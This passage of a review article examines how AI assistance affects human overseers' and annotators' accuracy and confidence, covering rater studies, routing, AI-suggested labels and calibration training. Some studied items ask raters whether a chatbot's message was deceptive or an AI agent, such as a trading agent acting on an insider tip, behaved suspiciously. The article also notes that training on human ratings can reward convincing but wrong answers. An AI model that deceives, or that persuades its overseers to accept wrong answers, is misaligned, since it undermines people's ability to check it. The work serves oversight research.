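### Checking AI behaviour with AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) has the largest collection of such judgments, with 35,613 from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions or logic puzzles. Others were closer to an overseer's work, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. The raters came from a group on Prolific who regularly do AI-related tasks, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

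Some raters worked without help from the study's AI models. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short justification. These answers appeared in random order, and raters weren't shown how confident the model was in them. A third group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which split each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people rated each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer as the committee's verdict.

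| Committee accuracy | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the committees did better on items the models got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. But an overseer is most useful when the model is wrong. Without help, committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. With Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%.

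Both kinds of help left raters with little independent work to do. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidates seldom chose the right one when Sonnet ranked another first. On the deception items, they did so in only 11% of such cases, although they didn't know Sonnet's ranking. Its justifications alone may have persuaded them.

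The researchers ran the conditions as separate Prolific studies, and it is not clear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the raters. On the robot tasks, for example, 11 people made all the unaided judgments, about 175 each, while 43 people worked with Gemini and made about 45 each. The extra practice could partly explain why the unaided raters caught more of the unsafe plans.

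The models that helped the raters also could not search the web, while the versions whose accuracy the researchers measured on the factual and cultural questions could. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of the harm may therefore come from giving people a weaker assistant than the model they were compared with.

### Did the raters know when they were wrong?

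Shi and colleagues collected raters' confidence in every answer but do not report how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, with or without help. The closest figure is for agreement within a committee, which had an AUROC of 0.64. That is well above chance but lower than the models' own stated confidence, which scored 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

Agreement is an imperfect substitute for confidence, because two people can agree on a bad answer, or both give up on a puzzle, and still look like a confident majority. On some of the logic puzzles, two raters agreed on "unknown, unknown, unknown" when the model had the right solution.

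The paper reports that people who worked with Gemini were more confident than unaided raters. They were also slightly more accurate overall, so the extra confidence may have been partly justified. But they were more accurate only on items that Gemini got right, and were less accurate on the ones it got wrong.

A few examples show that confidence can move either way when an AI misleads people. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider's tip and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. Three unaided raters correctly said the report was not deceptive, with an average confidence of 67%. Three others, who saw Sonnet's candidates, all gave the wrong answer, but their confidence averaged only 42%. Rechecking low-confidence answers would probably have caught this mistake.

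In the other example, raters chose which of two replies a user had preferred. Three unaided raters chose correctly with 50% confidence, while three who worked with Gemini chose the wrong reply with an average confidence of 75%. Rechecking the least confident answers would have missed those errors. The researchers picked both examples because every unaided rater was right and every assisted one was wrong, so the examples can't show which pattern is more common. The second example is also debatable, because the raters did not see the earlier conversation.

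### Choosing between the person and the model

If people and models make different mistakes, a system could use the person's answer on some items and the model's on others, which is called routing. On Shi and colleagues' items, a perfect router choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided committees would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

The gain is limited because people and models often fail on the same items. The correlation between unaided committees' correctness and the models' was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Committees and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of all items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between Sonnet and Gemini was higher, at 0.60, so a person was still a more useful second opinion than another model.

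The routers the researchers tested captured almost none of the possible gain. Most of them relied on the confidence of the model, the human raters or both. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help, the best router for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone. Even this comparison favors the routers, because the researchers chose the best one after seeing the results.

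One of the routers rescaled raters' confidence to match accuracy in earlier data, then used the model's answer unless the rater was more confident than the model. People who worked with Gemini were more confident than unaided raters, so this router used their answers more often. The system with Gemini-assisted raters was 0.5 points less accurate than the one with unaided raters, although the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.6).

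Assisted raters improved mainly on items where the model was right, and the router used the model's answer for most of those anyway. The router needed raters for the items the model got wrong, but the AI's help had made raters less accurate on those.

Routers can also discard correct human judgments. One router used the human answer only when Sonnet's confidence was low. On 77 items, it chose Sonnet's answer even though all three unaided raters had agreed on a different one, which the router that chose the more consistent side had used. The raters were right on 21 of these difficult items, Sonnet was right on 14, and both were wrong on 42, so even unanimous raters were usually wrong when they disagreed with Sonnet.

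### Showing evidence without a verdict

Routing has worked on a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI fact-checker, which could search the web, was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The raters, also recruited through Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

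The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

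This worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI. People didn't need to know when they themselves were right.

The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these 280 sentences. The figure marked "about" is an estimate from the published regression.

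| Shown to raters | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% |

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them more when it was right but hurt them badly when it was wrong. Showing two full arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate, avoided this harm but did not improve accuracy. People may have ignored the extra text.

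When the researchers used majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, overall accuracy rose further to 91.3%. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. By a later round, the accuracy of individual raters working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate (p = 0.004). The kind of help that suits people may change as they get better at a task.

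Although raters also gave their confidence on a four-point scale, Jain and colleagues did not analyze these ratings. The study shows how to make assisted judgments more accurate, but not whether people knew which of their judgments were right. Comparing confidence across the groups in the table would be especially useful. If people who followed a wrong verdict were as confident as those who correctly rejected it, rechecking low-confidence answers would not fix these errors.

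### What the clinical evidence can lend

The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that hiring experts would not be enough to make overseers less dependent on the AI. Wies and colleagues published counts that can be used to calculate clinicians' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's diagnosis, separately for the lesions the AI diagnosed correctly and incorrectly. The figures for raters in the 2026 collection show committee verdicts.

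| | AI wrong: alone → with AI | AI right: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians diagnosing melanoma | 49% → 34% | 70% → 82% |
| Raters with Sonnet's candidate answers | 37% → 21% | 76% → 84% |
| Raters with Gemini's smaller questions | 36% → 22% | 78% → 89% |

The clinicians were more accurate than the raters when the AI was wrong, but both groups lost roughly 15 points. The AI may not account for the whole change in either study, because the clinicians always saw its advice in a later session and the raters may not have been assigned at random. Even so, since such different groups had similar losses, the problem is unlikely to be confined to careless online workers.

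In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum experiment, wrong suggestions lowered clinicians' accuracy but not their average confidence. If overseers react the same way, their confidence ratings will not reveal the errors the AI caused. However, that result comes from only three images, and wrong suggestions about ECGs did lower doctors' confidence.

Figures for clinicians' calibration are much harder to apply to overseers. A dermatologist has seen thousands of skin lesions and learned the outcome of some of them, and even then her confidence separates right from wrong answers only moderately well. Someone checking a translation into Lojban for the first time has no such experience. The medical students in Helm and colleagues' study, whose confidence was barely related to whether they were right, may be a better comparison for most of the raters in these experiments.

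Language models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice than a misread X-ray. Most of the clinical programs classified images and were not trained to win a doctor's approval. Developers use human ratings to train language models, which can reward answers that look right to the rater even when they are wrong. Clinical studies could therefore underestimate how confident overseers will be when they misjudge an AI's answer.

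## Confidence on labels that the AI suggested

Many annotation projects have an AI propose a label for each item and ask people to accept or correct it. Developers may then train the next model on the accepted labels or test a model against them. Some projects also use annotators' confidence to decide which labels to recheck or how much each person's vote should count. These uses work only if annotators are less sure when they are wrong and if annotators who agree reached their answers independently. Both conditions may fail when everyone sees the same suggestion.

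### What suggestions did to confidence and to the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic. They marked which of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines, applied to each quote. Five people labelled each quote.

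One group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4. One saw them as a line of "suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options on the answer form.

At the end, annotators rated their overall confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. All the groups with suggestions were more confident than the group without, by a small to medium amount. They also felt they understood the task better. They may have been partly right, since suggestions can teach a newcomer how to use the labels. But they did not do significantly better on the test questions the researchers had mixed in. Those questions were easy, so a modest improvement might not have shown up.

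The paper contradicts itself about whether confidence rose in a smaller replication with conversations from Boston. One sentence lists "task confidence" among the ratings that rose, then says that confidence in the task did not rise. The paper's tables don't include the ratings, so the replication is not evidence for or against the main result.

The experiment also can't show whether the extra confidence was justified, because many quotes had several defensible labels and no agreed answer.

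Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. A small test in *AnnoABSA* (2026) found the opposite on a different labelling task, where AI suggestions cut the time per example from 35 seconds to 24.

The labels themselves moved a long way towards the model's.

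| Share of GPT-4's labels also applied by | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 annotators | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56 to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28 to 38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not stop this. Full agreement was highest when the labels were already highlighted. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data went from 4 quotes to 19, enough to change an analyst's conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

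### Whether experts notice a wrong suggestion

Crowdworkers may defer to AI more than experts do. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated the videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals, and analysed 26 of these errors.

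The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with those scores 1 or 2. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Their agreement ratings distinguished wrong scores from right ones moderately well (AUROC 0.77). These ratings measure trust in the AI's scores, and the study did not ask how confident the experts were in their own scores.

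An expert's rejection of an AI score would be a weaker sign of error in ordinary work, because the experiment contained unusually many errors. About one in four of the scores in this analysis was a planted error, but only 6 of the AI's 86 unaltered scores were more than one point off. If experts rejected those 6 as often as they rejected the planted errors, about three-quarters of their rejections would be false alarms, compared with two-fifths in the experiment. Real errors may also be harder to spot, since the researchers kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video.

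How often people notice a mistake depends heavily on what it takes to find it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online annotators to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the rules for which emissions count.

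Beck and colleagues did not ask about confidence. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, so the times show no sign that they doubted the wrong ones more.

### Sending doubtful labels to a second expert

Suppose a project sends every answer below 75% confidence to a second expert. The table shows the results of this rule for the hypothetical expert whose 100 cases were used to introduce the scores, assuming that the second expert corrects every error she sees.

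| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 30 | 26 |
| Answers sent for review | 50 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 8 |
| Errors left | 10 | 18 |

The AI made the expert slightly more accurate, but after review, accuracy is 82% with the AI and 90% without it.

Most of this loss comes from reviewing fewer answers. In both conditions, 40% of the reviewed answers are wrong, so each review is equally likely to find an error. If the project could review only 20 answers, 18 errors would remain with the AI and 22 without it. With 50 reviews, the project could check the assisted expert's 20 doubtful answers and 30 of her confident ones. That would catch about 15 of the 26 errors and leave 11, almost as few as the 10 left without the AI.

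A fixed confidence cut-off is risky because, if suggestions make annotators more confident, the project does fewer reviews even though nobody decided that fewer were needed. Setting the number of reviews in advance prevents this, but it doesn't help find the errors that annotators are sure about. The routers that Shi and colleagues tested, most of which relied on confidence, had much the same difficulty.

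The second expert should also work without seeing the AI's suggestion, or she may accept the same mistake. Dong's experts caught 44% of planted errors. If the second expert caught only that share of the errors in the labels she reviewed, she would correct three or four of the assisted expert's 26 errors.

### Weighting votes by confidence

When several people label the same item, a project can give more weight to those who are more confident. For a two-choice item, the best weight for a calibrated rater whose errors are independent of the others' is:

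Weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the rater's stated probability of being right. A rater at 50% gets no weight, and one at 90% gets twice as much as one at 75%. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a similar use of confidence in a 2018 study. Calma and colleagues combined labels with annotators' self-assessed confidence and found that this helped more as the number of wrong labels grew.

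Suppose two unaided raters choose the wrong label with 60% confidence, and a third chooses the right one with 75% confidence. The first two have a weight of 0.405 each, or 0.81 combined, and the third has a weight of 1.10, so the right label wins.

Suppose the first two had seen an AI suggest the wrong label and reported 80% confidence instead. Their combined weight would be about 2.77 (1.39 each), and the wrong label would win with about 84% probability.

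In this result, the raters are too confident, and the calculation treats one suggestion as two separate opinions. The table shows what happens when the project corrects one or both of these mistakes, assuming the two raters just repeated the suggestion and it deserved only 60% confidence.

| How the two votes count | Odds of wrong label to right | Probability given to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
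| Two votes at 80% | 16 to 3 | 84% |
| One shared vote at 80% | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Two votes at 60% | 2.25 to 3 | 43% |
| One shared vote at 60% | 1.5 to 3 | 33% |

Counting the votes once doesn't change the winning label here, but it lowers that label's probability from 84% to 57%, so the label would go to a second expert under the 75% rule. The double counting quickly gets worse with more raters. If five people repeated the same suggestion at 80% and nobody disagreed, the formula would give it a probability of 99.9%.

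Real raters usually think about the item as well as reading the suggestion, so their votes together should count as more than one independent opinion but fewer than one per rater. A project can't tell from the raters' confidence alone how much weight to give the votes.

### Why agreement becomes weaker evidence

Annotators who see the same suggestion can agree just because they all accepted it. In the teaching-video study, agreement between the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently. The experts probably were more consistent, but all 12 had seen the same scores, which could have brought their ratings closer together even if the scores had been poor.

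A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose annotators working alone are right on 70% of two-choice items, and an AI is right on 80%. When the AI suggests an answer, each annotator has a 50% chance of accepting it without thinking, and otherwise judges alone. Errors are otherwise independent.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 70% | 75% |
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 83% |
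| All five agree | 17% | 38% |
| All five are right, when they agree | 99% | 94% |

Each annotator becomes more accurate, but the majority vote of five becomes slightly less accurate. Voting removes mistakes that people make separately, but not a mistake that most of them took from the same source. Unanimous wrong labels rise from about 0.2% of items to 2.3%. These errors are the most harmful for a project that skips review when everyone agrees.

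The example makes AI suggestions look too harmful in one respect, because unaided people also share mistakes. In one of Dong's videos, the narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and the AI flagged the error. When human errors overlap like this, unaided panels are less accurate than the table indicates, and there is less independence for AI suggestions to remove.

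Majority voting can even make some errors more common. If five annotators independently checked each of Beck's figures, with the average chances of catching each kind of error, a majority would accept 82% of errors in applying the rules, compared with 69% for one annotator. The share of swapped digits accepted would fall from 18% to 4%.

Agreement between AI models has the same weakness. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a system for copying entries from old French medical directories. The system automatically accepts a field, such as a name or an address, when two models read it the same way, and sends it to a person when they differ. One pair of models had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 0.4% of fields.

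Two errors survived all the checks on a test page with 76 entries and about 380 fields. In one, the accent on a name looked like a speck of dirt. In the other, several models read a hyphen as a letter. Models and people misread the poor print in the same way. Yi also had people check 60 individual fields on which models had agreed. They found no mistakes, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

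*JABER* (2026) describes a method for combining labels from people and AI models. When judges agree, the method allows for two explanations: the label may be correct, or the judges may share a bias. It updates both as new judgments come in. In Yi's system, the reviewer sees two conflicting readings instead of one suggestion. This may make her less likely to defer, but Yi did not compare the two approaches.

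### Soft labels that record the AI's influence

Some developers train models on soft labels, which give each possible answer a share instead of naming one as correct. If three of five annotators choose an answer, it gets 60%. Others build each annotator's uncertainty into the label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) converted each annotator's "yes", "no" and "unsure" responses about an image into shares and a separate uncertainty score.

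A model can learn which items are ambiguous from the spread of people's answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that adjusting a model's confidence to fit majority-vote labels left it miscalibrated against that spread. A method that used the full spread reduced the calibration error by 55 to 87% compared with a standard method.

Suggestions distort this spread. Suppose 60% of unaided people would apply a label to an ambiguous quote, and half of assisted annotators accept the AI's choice. If the AI suggests the label, 80% of them will apply it. If it leaves the label out, only 30% will. The soft label then depends mostly on what the AI proposed, although the quote is as ambiguous as before.

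A model trained on the 80% version would learn to be overconfident. Testing it against labels made the same way would hide the problem, because 80% confidence would look perfectly calibrated. If the project also weights answers by confidence, and the suggestions have made annotators more confident in the suggested answers, the soft label will move even further from 60%.

### How assisted labels change a model's score

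Schroeder and colleagues measured how much a model's F1 score rises when it is evaluated against labels that annotators chose after seeing its suggestions. The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers took the majority's labels as correct, first from annotators who had worked without the model's suggestions and then from those who had seen them as text.

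| | Scored against unaided labels | Scored against labels made with its own suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns. Only the labels used to judge them had changed.

The lower scores may understate the model's accuracy. Unaided annotators often disagreed about these quotes, and errors in their labels would make a good model look worse. In the five-annotator example, the AI is right 80% of the time, but it would score only 70% against the majority's unaided labels and 93% against the assisted labels. Both scores are wrong, but a developer is more likely to question a low score than a high one.

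Labels made with an AI's suggestions can also bias comparisons between models. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct, but only 0.44 against people's labels. The two models evidently share ways of applying the labels that people don't. Labels made with GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably favour Llama as well, and could put a model that labels more like a person at a disadvantage.

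### When suggestions still improve the labels

When someone changes a label towards the AI's answer, the label may become more accurate, because a good model can find some of what people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators made their first judgment before seeing the model's. An expert then reviewed items on which the annotators and the model disagreed. The labels the annotators had chosen were mostly right, but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases where a label applied, and the model had found some of these. The share missed across all items was probably smaller, because the review concentrated on disputed ones.

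As with written explanations, suggestions help overall only if the AI is right often enough. Let *g* be the gain in the accuracy of the final labels on items the AI gets right, and *l* the loss on items it gets wrong. Suggestions improve the labels if:

AI's accuracy > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In the five-annotator example, suggestions raise one annotator's accuracy by 15 points when the AI is right and lower it by 35 when the AI is wrong. The suggestions therefore help one annotator only if the AI is right more than 70% of the time, which is the annotator's accuracy without them. When five annotators vote, the majority's accuracy rises by 13.6 points or falls by 60.2, so the AI must be right more than about 82% of the time. An AI that is right on 80% of items improves the labels when one person checks each item but makes them slightly worse when five people vote.

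Here, the final label is the one that remains after any voting and review. In the 100-case example, the expert was more accurate with the AI's help, but more errors remained after review. A team that checks only whether suggestions improve individual answers would miss both problems.

Accuracy must also be measured against a reference that the AI did not influence. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. The AI was trained on labels from the same collection. When the students worked with the AI, they made a decision, saw the AI's, and decided again.

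The researchers scored the changes against the collection's labels and against the verdicts of a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees. The panel judged 23 of the images too borderline to classify as healthy or arthritic.

| Reference | Images | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | All 50 | 184 | 59 |
| Collection's labels | 23 borderline | 116 | 26 |
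| Collection's labels | 27 clear | 68 | 33 |
| Panel's verdicts | 27 clear | 61 | 40 |

The AI corrected about three decisions for every one it turned from right to wrong, judged by the collection's labels. Most of that benefit came from the borderline images, where it moved students towards the collection's way of classifying them. Judged by the panel's verdicts on the clear images, the ratio was only about 1.5 to one. The panel may also be wrong, because its members agreed only slightly on the exact grades before they discussed them.

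The students also rated their confidence before and after seeing each of the AI's predictions, but Baltay and colleagues did not analyse whether those ratings matched the students' accuracy. The study's records could show whether students became more confident when the AI's prediction led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and whether reviewing low-confidence answers would have caught those mistakes.

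## Ways to obtain more trustworthy confidence reports

If an annotator rates her confidence only after seeing the AI's answer, nobody can tell how much of that confidence comes from her own reading of the item. The simplest remedy is to ask for her answer and her confidence both before and after she sees the AI's answer.

### Recording an answer before the advice

Experts who answer before seeing the AI's advice can't simply repeat it, and comparing their first and second answers shows whether they deferred to it. However, the AI can still influence their first confidence rating. In Li and colleagues' income experiment, people's confidence moved towards the AI's even though they reported it before seeing each prediction.

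Committing to an answer could also make people ignore good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and next steps. One group saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them.

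Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. The difference between the two final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and order also made almost no difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a patient would notice (p = 0.026). Answering first may therefore lower physicians' scores on those parts. It also took about a minute longer per case, although chance could also explain that difference.

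When physicians assessed a case before consulting the AI, the researchers could compare their scores before and after. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The researchers could not make this comparison for the AI-first group because it had no earlier scores.

The trial also exposed a flaw in the usual way of asking for a second opinion. The AI was told to analyse the case independently, but the physicians had pasted in their own answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where it answered first.

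An AI's agreement with an expert is weaker evidence that she is right if the AI sometimes copies her answer. Suppose she is right on 70% of two-choice cases and the AI is right on 80%, with independent errors. When they agree, she is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the AI repeats her answer in half of the cases and judges independently in the rest. They agree in 81 cases out of 100, and she is right in 63 of those, or 78%. If she doesn't know about the copying, she will be 12 points overconfident whenever the AI agrees with her. An easy fix is to record her answer where the AI can't see it until it has produced its own.

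In Everett and colleagues' trial, 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the other group agreed afterwards that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Average scores also rose, so some of that confidence was probably deserved. But the researchers did not ask physicians how confident they were in each case, so the trial can't show whether either order left them better calibrated.

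### Training people to judge their own accuracy

Ma and colleagues compared three ways of improving people's confidence ratings before any AI is involved. They randomly assigned 241 members of the public to one of the three or to a control group, and every participant predicted whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Method | What participants did | Calibration error, compared with control | Main cost |
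|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Before rating confidence, named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower | More mental effort |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No significant change | Needs a payment scheme |
| Feedback | First made 20 practice predictions, saw each correct answer, then saw their accuracy at each level of confidence | Lower | Extra time, and cases with known answers |

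All three groups were also more accurate than the control group. The researchers suggest that the exercises made people think harder.

The betting scheme had little chance of working, because it gave people no reason to be precise. A correct answer won the stake and a wrong one lost it, so for someone whose chance of being right is *p*:

Expected gain = stake × (2*p* − 1)

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so someone who is 55% sure should bet the maximum, just like someone who is 95% sure. The maximum stake was also worth only five cents. A payment that falls as the Brier score rises would be a better test, because someone who believes she has a 70% chance of being right earns the most, on average, by saying 70%.

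The feedback was also flawed. After each practice prediction, people saw whether their confidence "matched" the result, and a confident wrong answer was labeled overconfident. If 80% counts as confident, a perfectly calibrated person would see that label on one in five of her 80% answers. The summary at the end was sounder because it compared accuracy with confidence over many answers.

Participants could not tell that the training had improved their calibration. The control group had the worst calibration but rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the "think the opposite" and feedback groups rated theirs. Asking overseers whether they feel well calibrated therefore cannot replace measuring their calibration.

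In another experiment, 117 people did the same task with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had completed the feedback session were better calibrated than the untrained group before they saw the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected its correct advice less often than the untrained group, but followed its wrong advice about as often.

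Going with the more confident side leads to mistakes when the AI's confidence is misleading, and the trained group made more mistakes than the untrained group on those items. Such items are common even with a well-calibrated AI. In the 20 cases the researchers chose for their first study, the AI was right with low confidence on six and wrong with high confidence on one.

The trained group ended up more accurate, but most of that advantage existed before they saw the AI's advice. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, and the advice did not improve them significantly. They had also seen 20 extra cases with the correct answers, so they may have learned more about what people earn. A control group that practised on the same cases without feedback on its confidence would show whether the practice or the feedback made the difference. Ma and colleagues recommend testing users' calibration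 before deploying a system, and training them only if they need it.

### Changing what the AI shows

Changing the display reaches all users at once, without taking time from each of them as training does. The obvious change is to show the AI's uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), participants' confidence matched their accuracy best when they saw the AI's uncertainty, less well when they saw only its prediction, and worst when they had no AI. However, Ma and colleagues had 94 people predict incomes with or without seeing the AI's confidence, and found no significant difference in calibration or accuracy.

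Another option is to give people something to check the AI's answer against. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, did this by showing four other X-rays in which physicians had confirmed the diagnosis the AI proposed. If the new X-ray doesn't look like these examples, the physician has a reason to doubt the AI. Unlike a heatmap, the examples don't depend on the AI's explanation of its answer.

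The researchers had 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnose 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Each physician saw three X-rays in each of the four conditions. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Shown to the physician | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
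| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and example X-rays | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The last column weights the first two by how often the AI was right. The example X-rays did best, but each figure in the first column has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the study can't show that they beat the plain diagnosis. They also didn't help physicians catch the AI's errors. Physicians' accuracy on the X-rays the AI got wrong was about 25% in every condition, including the one without AI, so those X-rays were probably hard for everyone.

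Physicians' confidence barely changed, whichever display they saw and whether or not the AI was right. With the example X-rays, they were right more than twice as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, yet they felt almost equally sure in both cases. Solomon and colleagues emphasise that the examples helped most when physicians had low confidence. About 30% of those answers were right with the examples, compared with about 15% with the plain diagnosis. That is good for patients, but it also means a second expert who reviews the low-confidence answers will find fewer mistakes per review. The number of low-confidence answers in each condition was probably small, so both percentages are rough.

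A third possibility is to tell people how well the AI has done on similar cases. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw on an experiment with 272 people that tested five ways of describing an AI's performance to users. Stating its overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Describing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

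Knowing only an AI's overall accuracy doesn't help someone decide which of its answers to reject. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of typical cases and 50% of unusual ones, and a quarter of cases are unusual, so it is right 80% of the time overall. A doctor who is right on 70% of both kinds and knows only the AI's overall accuracy should always follow it, and will be right 80% of the time. If she knows its accuracy on each kind, she can follow it on typical cases and trust herself on unusual ones, which raises her accuracy to 85%. Her confidence can also become more accurate, because she no longer has to treat the AI's answers as equally reliable on both kinds of case.

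Finding enough similar cases is difficult. If the AI was right on 10 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on them could be from about 30% to 70%. A looser definition of "similar" brings in more cases but makes the accuracy figure less specific to the case at hand. The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI better. The reported gains were in decisions, so better calibration among clinicians is hoped for but not yet shown.

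### Adapting the help to the user's trust

The displays so far are the same for every user, although some users may need encouragement to consider the AI's advice and others may need a warning. One way to help both groups is to show arguments for both sides, which helped people catch more of a model's errors in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead choose the argument to suit the user's current level of trust.

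Participants worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors diagnosing written cases accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

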